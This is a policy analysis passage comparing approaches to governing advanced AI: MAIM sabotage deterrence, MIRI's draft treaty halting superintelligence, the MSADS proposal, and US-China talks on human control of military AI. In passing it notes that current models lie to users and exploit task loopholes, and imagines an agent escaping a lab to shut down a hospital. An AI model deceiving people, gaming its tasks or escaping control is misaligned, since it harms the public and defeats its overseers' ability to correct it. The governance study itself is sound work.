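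Mazarr makes the same criticism more harshly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less pessimistic about the saboteurs' chances because compute is still concentrated in a few places. China might also insert hidden malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so, which could make the United States hesitate to trust them in its armed forces.

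Abecassis offers some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and players don't risk their own cities. If real states behaved the same way, both governments could tolerate the sabotage, and neither would be under much pressure to accept inspectors.

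Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would at least slow a determined racer and expose its intentions. This is plausible, but it concedes a lot. Slowing a racer allows more time for negotiation, but deterrence leads to agreement only if the racer decides that negotiation is the better option. Whether many racers would decide that is still a matter of opinion on both sides.

### The dispute over the red line

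A red line deters a state only if the state can't get what it wants without crossing the line, and if its rival can see when it does cross. Abecassis thinks a ban on fully automated AI research meets neither condition well. In MIRI's essay, he calls the deployment of AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement the latest point at which anyone could choose to react. The same systems that write ordinary software could start designing their successors, and some people think the process could then move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

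He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps so small that none justifies an attack. Each new model speeds up its developers' work a little more, and there may be no day on which assistance becomes automation. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that a recursion requires, would not solve this. A model that gets better at programming generally gets better at AI research too, developers can't reliably predict the next model's abilities, and those abilities can grow after the main training ends.

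Abecassis also finds a circularity here. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish an activity that it can't detect without inspections. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening assets that aren't clearly part of dangerous AI development, but he recognises that this is close to blackmail and that states would resist it. This is a real gap in the argument, though the problem may not be completely circular, since spies can detect some things and a state could begin by demanding access where its spies are already suspicious.

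Abecassis would rather put the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule this out. They say the same transparency measures could support an earlier line if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, so the two sides are closer than they sound. A limit on chips or data centres is easier to observe, but it leaves a complying state with less permitted AI. In the model above, this lowers $B$ and makes racing more tempting.

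In 2025 there were only arguments about what the approach to a recursion would look like. By autumn 2026 there was some evidence, most of it from the companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

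Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from AI-assisted research, so none of this counts as a recursion by their definition. A September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham also found that the feedback loops in which better AI speeds up AI development were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. States can therefore still set a red line at recursion, and MAIM's proponents can fairly say that the distinction is still meaningful.

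The same figures support Abecassis's point about salami slicing. Anthropic's share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, without any event that a foreign government could have called a violation. It is hard to say what share would count as one, since even at 90% Anthropic could claim that its research was not fully autonomous. An intelligence agency would also have trouble checking a number that depends on how the company's own models rate its work.

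Cunningham's result raises a further difficulty because MAIM's red line mentions autonomy, while rivals care mostly about acceleration, which is a different thing. Research could begin to accelerate by itself while people still approved each step, so the danger would arrive before anyone crossed the line. Or a company could fully automate its research but be held up by a shortage of chips, and a rival might then attack a project that wasn't about to accelerate out of control. Negotiators would probably need to define both autonomy and acceleration, and agree on how companies should measure them, before either side could use the line to justify an attack or an inspection.

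### Secrecy and hardening

The most important objection for an agreement is that threats of sabotage give states a reason to hide their progress. A state that expects an attack on its best project will want that project to look slow and unimportant. Arnold expects extreme secrecy, aggressive counterespionage and perhaps disinformation. For example, China might release false information that understates its progress. He calls this rational, since China would be trying to avoid sabotage. It would also be rational for the United States. Each side has a second reason to keep out the other's spies, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

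Hiding sites does more damage to verification than to sabotage. A saboteur needs to find only some of a rival's important sites, but inspectors certifying a state's compliance need reasonable confidence that they know about all of them. A few years of concealment would leave secret facilities and false records, and a government that later wanted an agreement would have to either admit to them or enter the agreement lying about them.

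Hendrycks and Khoja think that without MAIM, states would race in secret and harden their facilities, but their critics think MAIM itself is likely to cause this. The disagreement depends on whether a threatened state would rather reassure its rival or protect itself. Neither side offers much evidence, though Iran's response to the sabotage of its nuclear programme is an obvious case to study. A threat to attack anyone who builds underground might discourage some bunkers, but it would do little about small sites that nobody has found.

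One commenter on Delaney's review expects a low-level sabotage regime to collapse after a few years. He estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of the same training to about a third each year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A state could then train a dangerous model at a secret site. Alternatively, AI systems might secure their own code so well that cyberattacks stopped working. *Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, similarly warns that if advanced projects can use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own security flaws, covert sabotage may fail and leave missiles as the only credible threat.

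Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence in that paper. They think it could allow more time for technical safety research and for the laws and institutions that would make advanced AI less dangerous. But they expect the extra time to help with laws and institutions only "insofar as it does not undermine cooperation". They consider international agreement essential to any acceptable way of developing AGI, so delay is much less useful if governments grow more suspicious of one another in the meantime. They leave open whether deterrence would on balance raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, since a race would raise it too.

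Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. That could be fair if the target is a real bid for dominance. In practice both governments would claim to be defending themselves, and a government that had just lost an ordinary data centre to sabotage would not accept the other's claim.

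Some of the critics' remedies would also make verification harder. Wildeford and Delaney describe, but don't endorse, an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, promises massive retaliation and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. Mazarr wants both countries to pledge not to attack each other's AI, but also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly relies on making the American AI industry more resilient.

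Hiding data centres is worse for an agreement than hardening them. Inspectors can visit a bunker if they know where it is, but not a site that nobody has declared. A bunker's owner may also be more willing to admit inspectors if a leaked floor plan wouldn't help anyone destroy it. A state that wanted protection now and an agreement later could therefore harden its data centres while continuing to declare where they are. This would conflict with MAIM, because hardening weakens the threat on which MAIM's standoff depends.

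## The view that a treaty should come first, with enforcement written into it

Threats of sabotage give states a reason to hide data centres that an agreement would need them to declare. MIRI's governance researchers, including David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, would start with a treaty instead of deterrence. The treaty would set a limit and specify when states may use force to defend it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing AI. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version with the same limits, which refers readers to the 2025 text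 for the articles. They describe their numbers as best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

### Why a standoff would not be enough

MAIM relies on rivals' fear of one another, but Scher and colleagues most fear a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers never intended. It would be as deadly in friendly hands as in hostile ones. Training produces an AI's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside the model. Nobody can read from those numbers why the model acts as it does, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Today's models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

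Threats of sabotage address this only indirectly, because the restraint they put on AI development depends on fear of the rival and weakens as relations improve. Two governments that no longer feared each other would have little reason for sabotage, but they and their companies would still want the income from better AI, and could lose control of what they built.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that even allies would fear a loss of control. If governments believe this, they have a reason to disrupt a recursion even if they trust the people running it. But the deterrent then depends on the same belief about AI that a treaty requires. The deterrent also mainly covers recursion, while a company might reach a misaligned superintelligence with people still directing the research at every stage. The draft treaty limits large training runs regardless of who designs them or why.

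Barnett and Scher rated the risks of their four scenarios in 2025. They rated a world of sabotage threats as medium risk for losing control of AI and high risk for war, and an internationally agreed halt as low risk for both. These ratings are their own judgement, and they already favoured a halt. Still, they saw a lower risk of losing control under sabotage threats than under an American national project or the present light regulation, so they do think the threats would slow AI development.

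### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections. The Council acts only by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the register of chips, coordinates the inspectors, tests new models and updates the technical definitions. Its Director-General can change the main limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto anything the Technical Body decides.

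Other states could join the agreement without joining the Council. They could request inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, even if the other states objected. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI, and they want few vetoes so that the rules can change quickly. They leave room for a larger Council and concede that the major powers will join only if membership suits their interests. Russia, India and France would surely ask for seats, and each new seat would add a veto.

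The two leading powers wouldn't have to trust the inspecting body, because it would have to give both of them everything it collects, unfiltered, and each would also run checks with its own intelligence services. All members would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or conceal prohibited work from them.

The weak point is the short-notice inspection. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, up to twenty times a year, but the Council can call an inspection only by consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the Council, each could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious and might persuade the other side more than an inspection would have, but inspectors still couldn't enter the site.

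### The limits on training and research

The draft sets rules for training runs according to their size in FLOP. Anyone may carry out a run below $10^{22}$ without permission. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, the developer must submit its code and data for review beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body can pause the run if the results look worrying. States ban larger runs, but the body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

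A separate ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released copies, but states can try to limit how much people improve them.

These are low limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of operations and leave a margin. That margin shrinks as training methods improve. By their estimate, reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as many operations each year as it did the year before. If that trend has continued since mid-2025, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in November 2026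 achieves roughly what $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP did in mid-2025, which was the scale of DeepSeek's R1. The July 2026 version of the draft kept the same limit.

A bigger difficulty is that the draft mainly controls how people train models and leaves them fairly free to run existing ones. In August 2025 its authors thought existing systems were not obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter. They warned that once a system was good enough, governments would also have to control its use, which is more intrusive. According to Anthropic, Claude now leads a good part of the company's research, so a halt signed now would probably need those stricter controls from the start.

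The limits on research would keep developers from using better methods to get around the limits on training. States would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips and how they are made. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as banned or controlled (permitted under supervision). Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

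Each state would set up an agency to explain the rules to its researchers and punish those who break them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. These staff are few enough to keep track of, but the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be much harder to monitor.

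### How far an unregistered cluster could get

The draft treaty would require states to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cheater might keep a group of chips at exactly that limit to avoid monitoring.

One H100 can perform $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and that the chips achieve half their theoretical maximum. Assume also that they run without a break, and that every 8-bit operation counts in full towards the limit, as the draft's definition requires. The time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP is then

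$$T = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (2 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 731\ \text{days}.$$

A cheater would need two years, or four if the training has to use 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical", which seems fair. The same cluster would pass the $10^{22}$ reporting threshold in 7.3 days.

The two-year figure applies only to a model trained from scratch. A cheat who downloaded a powerful open model and trained it further would reach the $10^{23}$ ceiling in 73 days. The calculation also assumes that methods do not improve, so the chip limit depends on the research limits. If methods kept improving threefold each year, after two years the same result would take a ninth of the operations, and the 16 chips could produce it in 81 days.

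Larger clusters are faster, so the states would register them first. On the same assumptions, the plan in the draft's appendix compares as follows.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | year 2 |

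Except for the very largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably know about already, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster that started on the first day could finish a prohibited run. This is a sensible way to order the work. But Article V itself gives states only 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest. In the meantime, foreign inspectors couldn't easily tell whether the authorities had failed to find a cluster or were hiding it.

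### The steps before the halt

A treaty-first approach can still allow for preparation before the treaty is signed. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and, if that succeeds, building superintelligence.

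The early steps are much like those Hendrycks and Khoja recommend during a standoff. Both routes also end in roughly the same way, with superintelligence under international supervision. The drafters would resume development only after something like a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Some readers who share their fears complain that the draft has no exit plan, and indeed nobody can say when those conditions would be met.

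Hendrycks and Khoja count on the threat of sabotage to get states to negotiate, while Scher and colleagues count on leaders coming to understand the danger from AI itself.

### What happens to a violator

The draft permits states to disrupt a violator's facilities. Article XII lists cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes among its "Protective Actions". The draft thus sets out a procedure for the airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

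An ordinary dispute starts with a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complainant, the Council can examine the evidence and call an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

But any member with "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement may act alone, without waiting for the Council. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, keep harm to civilians low where practical, and not serve as cover for regime change or taking territory. As soon as security permits, the state must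 publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews the case afterwards and can penalise a state that misused the article.

This procedure would restrain a middling power, but it would do much less in a dispute between the United States and China because the Council needs consensus. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China could apparently block a finding that China had broken the rules, and the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Each government would then rely on its own judgement of what the other would tolerate, as it does under MAIM.

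Another problem is that the owner of a hidden cluster has five days to reply to an accusation. On the assumptions used above, a cluster of about 2,300 H100s could finish a prohibited run in that time. A run of that size probably wouldn't produce anything dangerous, because the limit is deliberately low, and the accuser would usually do better to wait. Yet under Article II, members must assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. This spares them an argument about motives, but it makes a minor breach look like grounds for an attack.

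### What it keeps from the standoff

Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and say they spelled it out because clear threats work better. Like MAIM, their draft has each leading power spy on the other with its own agencies and leaves a single state free to attack on its own evidence. It also keeps data centres exposed, which MAIM depends on, since one purpose of gathering chips into fewer places is to make them easier to disable.

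The largest change is to the red line. Nobody can say exactly when research becomes fully autonomous, whereas $10^{24}$ is a definite threshold, well below the point where the treaty's drafters expect danger. This partly answers Abecassis's objection about salami slicing, though research would still need a vaguer line of its own. States would also declare their sites rather than leave rivals to find them. A state that used force would have to explain itself in public, while MAIM allows covert sabotage that nobody admits to. A government accused of cheating would have only five days to answer, but under a tacit standoff it might not learn of the accusation until its power supply was sabotaged.

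The threat of force also applies to states that leave. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked if it later works towards superintelligence. It is hard to imagine either leading power giving up or disabling this hardware on request. The commentary mentions stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but the draft doesn't require them.

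### The multi-sovereign alternative

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal that its author is still revising, would extend MAIM to many more states. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. At first, it would make decisions through a streamlined process modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The organisation and every participating state would each keep the means to watch for dangerous development anywhere and stop it. These means range from a shared off switch to, in extreme cases, an attack by one state.

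Like Scher and colleagues, the author doubts that a balance between rivals is enough. Even states with equally good AI would compete to automate their industries fastest, partly for wealth and partly because robots and factories can switch quickly to military work. But their draft halts progress, whereas MSADS lets it continue inside the shared facilities, up to thresholds that the members adjust. MSADS makes a pause easier to coordinate but doesn't require one, so its protection against misalignment depends on the organisation recognising the danger in time.

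The proposals also differ on who should act first. The draft depends on Washington and Beijing to start. MSADS proposes that countries such as France and Britain start by forming an open coalition and announcing, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against a reckless project. They could do this even if Washington and Beijing refused to negotiate. It would also require medium-sized powers to threaten the United States, on which several of them rely for defence.

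Giving many states the power to intervene is meant to prevent tyranny by the organisation or any one member, but it also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose, for illustration, that each state independently had a 1% chance a year of attacking by mistake. The chance of at least one such attack would be about 2% a year with two states and nearly 10% with ten. Whatever the true figure, some increase seems unavoidable. The draft has the same problem on paper, since Article XII lets any member act, although few of its smaller members could do much to an American or Chinese data centre.

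MSADS also criticises treaties like MIRI's. It estimates that better methods multiply what a fixed stock of chips can do by about ten each year, so inspectors who watch large clusters will miss more and more. This is a fair worry about MIRI's draft, but it applies equally to an organisation whose power comes from holding most of the chips.

### Objections to the draft

The usual objection is that no government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, and they admit that the United States would give up its lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed officials could change minds. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues add that tens of thousands of people signed a statement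 in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

All this shows that the political will for a treaty might appear, but it doesn't explain how to produce it. The deterrence view has the advantage here, because governments already fear their rivals and needn't be persuaded of anything new about AI alignment. But a draft treaty is useful however the will arises. Leaders frightened by an accident would have little time to work out thresholds and inspection rules, and a draft might help them even if they kept only half of it.

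The research bans trouble people who accept the rest of the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it here as necessary. Besides the steady threefold gain each year, they point to sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold saving, worth about two years of ordinary progress. A very different approach to AI might need few chips, or no specialised ones. The precedents they cite are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Export rules held back private cryptography only until 1996. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect, and a ban matters most in that case.

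The powers needed to track chips and researchers could also serve a dictator. The draft acknowledges this but argues that the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison persuades only someone who thinks that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it well enough to use it.

Countries outside the treaty are another problem, because it would fail if even one of them built the AI it prohibits. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which would also give outsiders a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the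 chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues believe that American and Chinese pressure would bring in nearly everyone else, and they would allow force against any country that still refused. Force may be realistic against a small country, but they give no separate procedure for a holdout with nuclear weapons, where an airstrike on a data centre could start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

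It is also unclear whether the force would be legal. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that superintelligence would arrive too fast for states to wait. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as precedents, but the fact that states have carried out such attacks is poor evidence that they are legal.

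The better argument for this view is that governments would use force anyway, so a treaty might as well define when and how. The argument has some legal weight among members, because each would have agreed beforehand not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. But the draft can't make it lawful to attack a country that never signed. The Security Council could, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto it.

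## The view that rivals should compete and agree only on shared dangers

Judging by their statements, Washington and Beijing both intend to keep competing in AI and to cooperate only where an accident or a misunderstanding would hurt them both. They would warn each other when an AI system caused serious trouble and keep people in command of weapons. Neither government has proposed anything like MIRI's treaty. Of the four views, the two presidents have come closest to endorsing this one.

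### The case for a narrow agreement

The clearest American version of this view comes from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who has led the AI talks with China. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the subject had two "very different" components. One was the race in "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. "We must stay ahead," he said. The other was the danger of a machine launching a major military operation by itself, and he thought agreeing to prevent this had "nothing to do with competition".

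Beijing prefers to talk about human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping at the White House in September, urging both countries to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to reduce AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Shenzhen quotation in the English version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

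Xi's formula covers much more than Bessent's. Taken literally, it would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence that people couldn't control, a ban that MIRI also wants. But Chinese officials haven't explained what a developer would have to do differently, and China gives up little by using the formula while it is behind in AI.

There is a good argument for starting with shared dangers. A state that limits its AI development gives up something its rival may secretly keep, but it gives up very little by warning that rival about an accident. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a Chinese laboratory and shut down an American hospital. China would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered this, since Washington might otherwise retaliate, so it would have a reason to send a warning even without inspections. Similarly, neither president gains anything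 from letting software start a nuclear war.

Agreements limited to shared dangers can also begin now, under leaders who distrust each other and dislike regulation. They would be useful under the other views too. A MAIM standoff could lead to war if one side mistook an ordinary failure for sabotage, and the six stages that Scher and colleagues outline include secure channels between officials well before any halt.

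The argument gets weaker as the promises get broader. A state loses almost nothing by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, but it might lose a battle by making its drones wait for a person's approval. A promise about ordinary military operations is therefore much more tempting to break.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their summaries of the meeting, but they created no way to check it, and neither seems likely to show the other how its launch orders work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen meeting, treats this understanding as the forerunner of the one Bessent announced two years later.

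Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) recorded an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. The presidents did meet again, which was the only result anyone could check.

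Officials prepared slowly for the September summit. *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (Prokerala) reports that Bessent had only limited talks about AI at a meeting of G20 finance ministers because Beijing's designated official, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, wasn't there. Meanwhile, academics and think-tank researchers from both countries were discussing the shared dangers in "Track Two" talks, which *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes as an informal network of dialogues.

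Bessent and He finally met in New York shortly before the summit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first of Trump's second term, but Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

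Trump's public position that week was different. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi made his remark about human control hours later, standing next to Trump.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two short texts that came out of the summit. In both, the governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The governments also used different names for the technology. Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, would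 only say that it "respects the US side's wording", and it kept writing "AI". The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason for caution when one government announces what the other has agreed to.

Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump wanted to show that none of this would slow American AI. The next day he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

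Outsiders can check whether the September promises produce a meeting and a working channel, but they can't yet judge the channel's quality. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments hadn't announced a separate date for the talks. They may never have intended one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) described the promised exchange as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, a conversation between two leaders with a crowded agenda replaced a working session of specialists.

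### The Shenzhen understanding

The Chinese government published its account of the Shenzhen meeting the same day, 19 November. It included Xi's line about human control and a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

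Back in Washington the next day, Trump sounded rather different. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

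Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

VOA points out that no written statement after the talks mentioned this understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control but named no limits on military systems. The public evidence is therefore an American minister's description of a private conversation. His description may well be accurate, since Xi had already accepted a narrower version with Biden. But with no document to contradict it, Beijing could later deny having agreed to anything beyond its own general wording.

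Even if both presidents meant exactly what Bessent reported, their generals would still need to know what it requires. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The term "fully autonomous" makes MAIM's red line similarly unclear.

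The Chinese and American armed forces both have reasons to settle for very little human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He fears that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever AI recommends. In the United States, Frudd reports, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in such systems have not passed.

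The next opportunity to put an agreement in writing is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on Reuters. Trump and Xi expect to meet there, but the American government has been trying to shorten the G20's agenda, and a trade truce that expires on 10 January will probably take up much of their time. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international AI "pact" at the Manchester summit in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, he is expected to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks. He would need both Washington and Beijing to accept the result.

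### How an incident channel would work

Commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but setting up a line is easier than deciding how to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the outset that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, EconoTimes found the same gaps and no word on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

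VOA asked several specialists how a channel for sharing warnings might work. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, would first have each country require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it never receives. The Chinese government could presumably order this quickly. In the United States, Trump had just written "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can punish a company after an accident, but the channel would need someone to collect reports during it.

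The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold might produce so many reports of minor intrusions that officials stopped paying attention. Under Chan's, an agent could spend a week inside a power company's network without either government having to report it, as long as it didn't disrupt the electricity supply.

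Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff answer the messages, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but she would want news of either to reach both leaders quickly if it affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The staff would therefore need a way to reach their president without going through many other offices.

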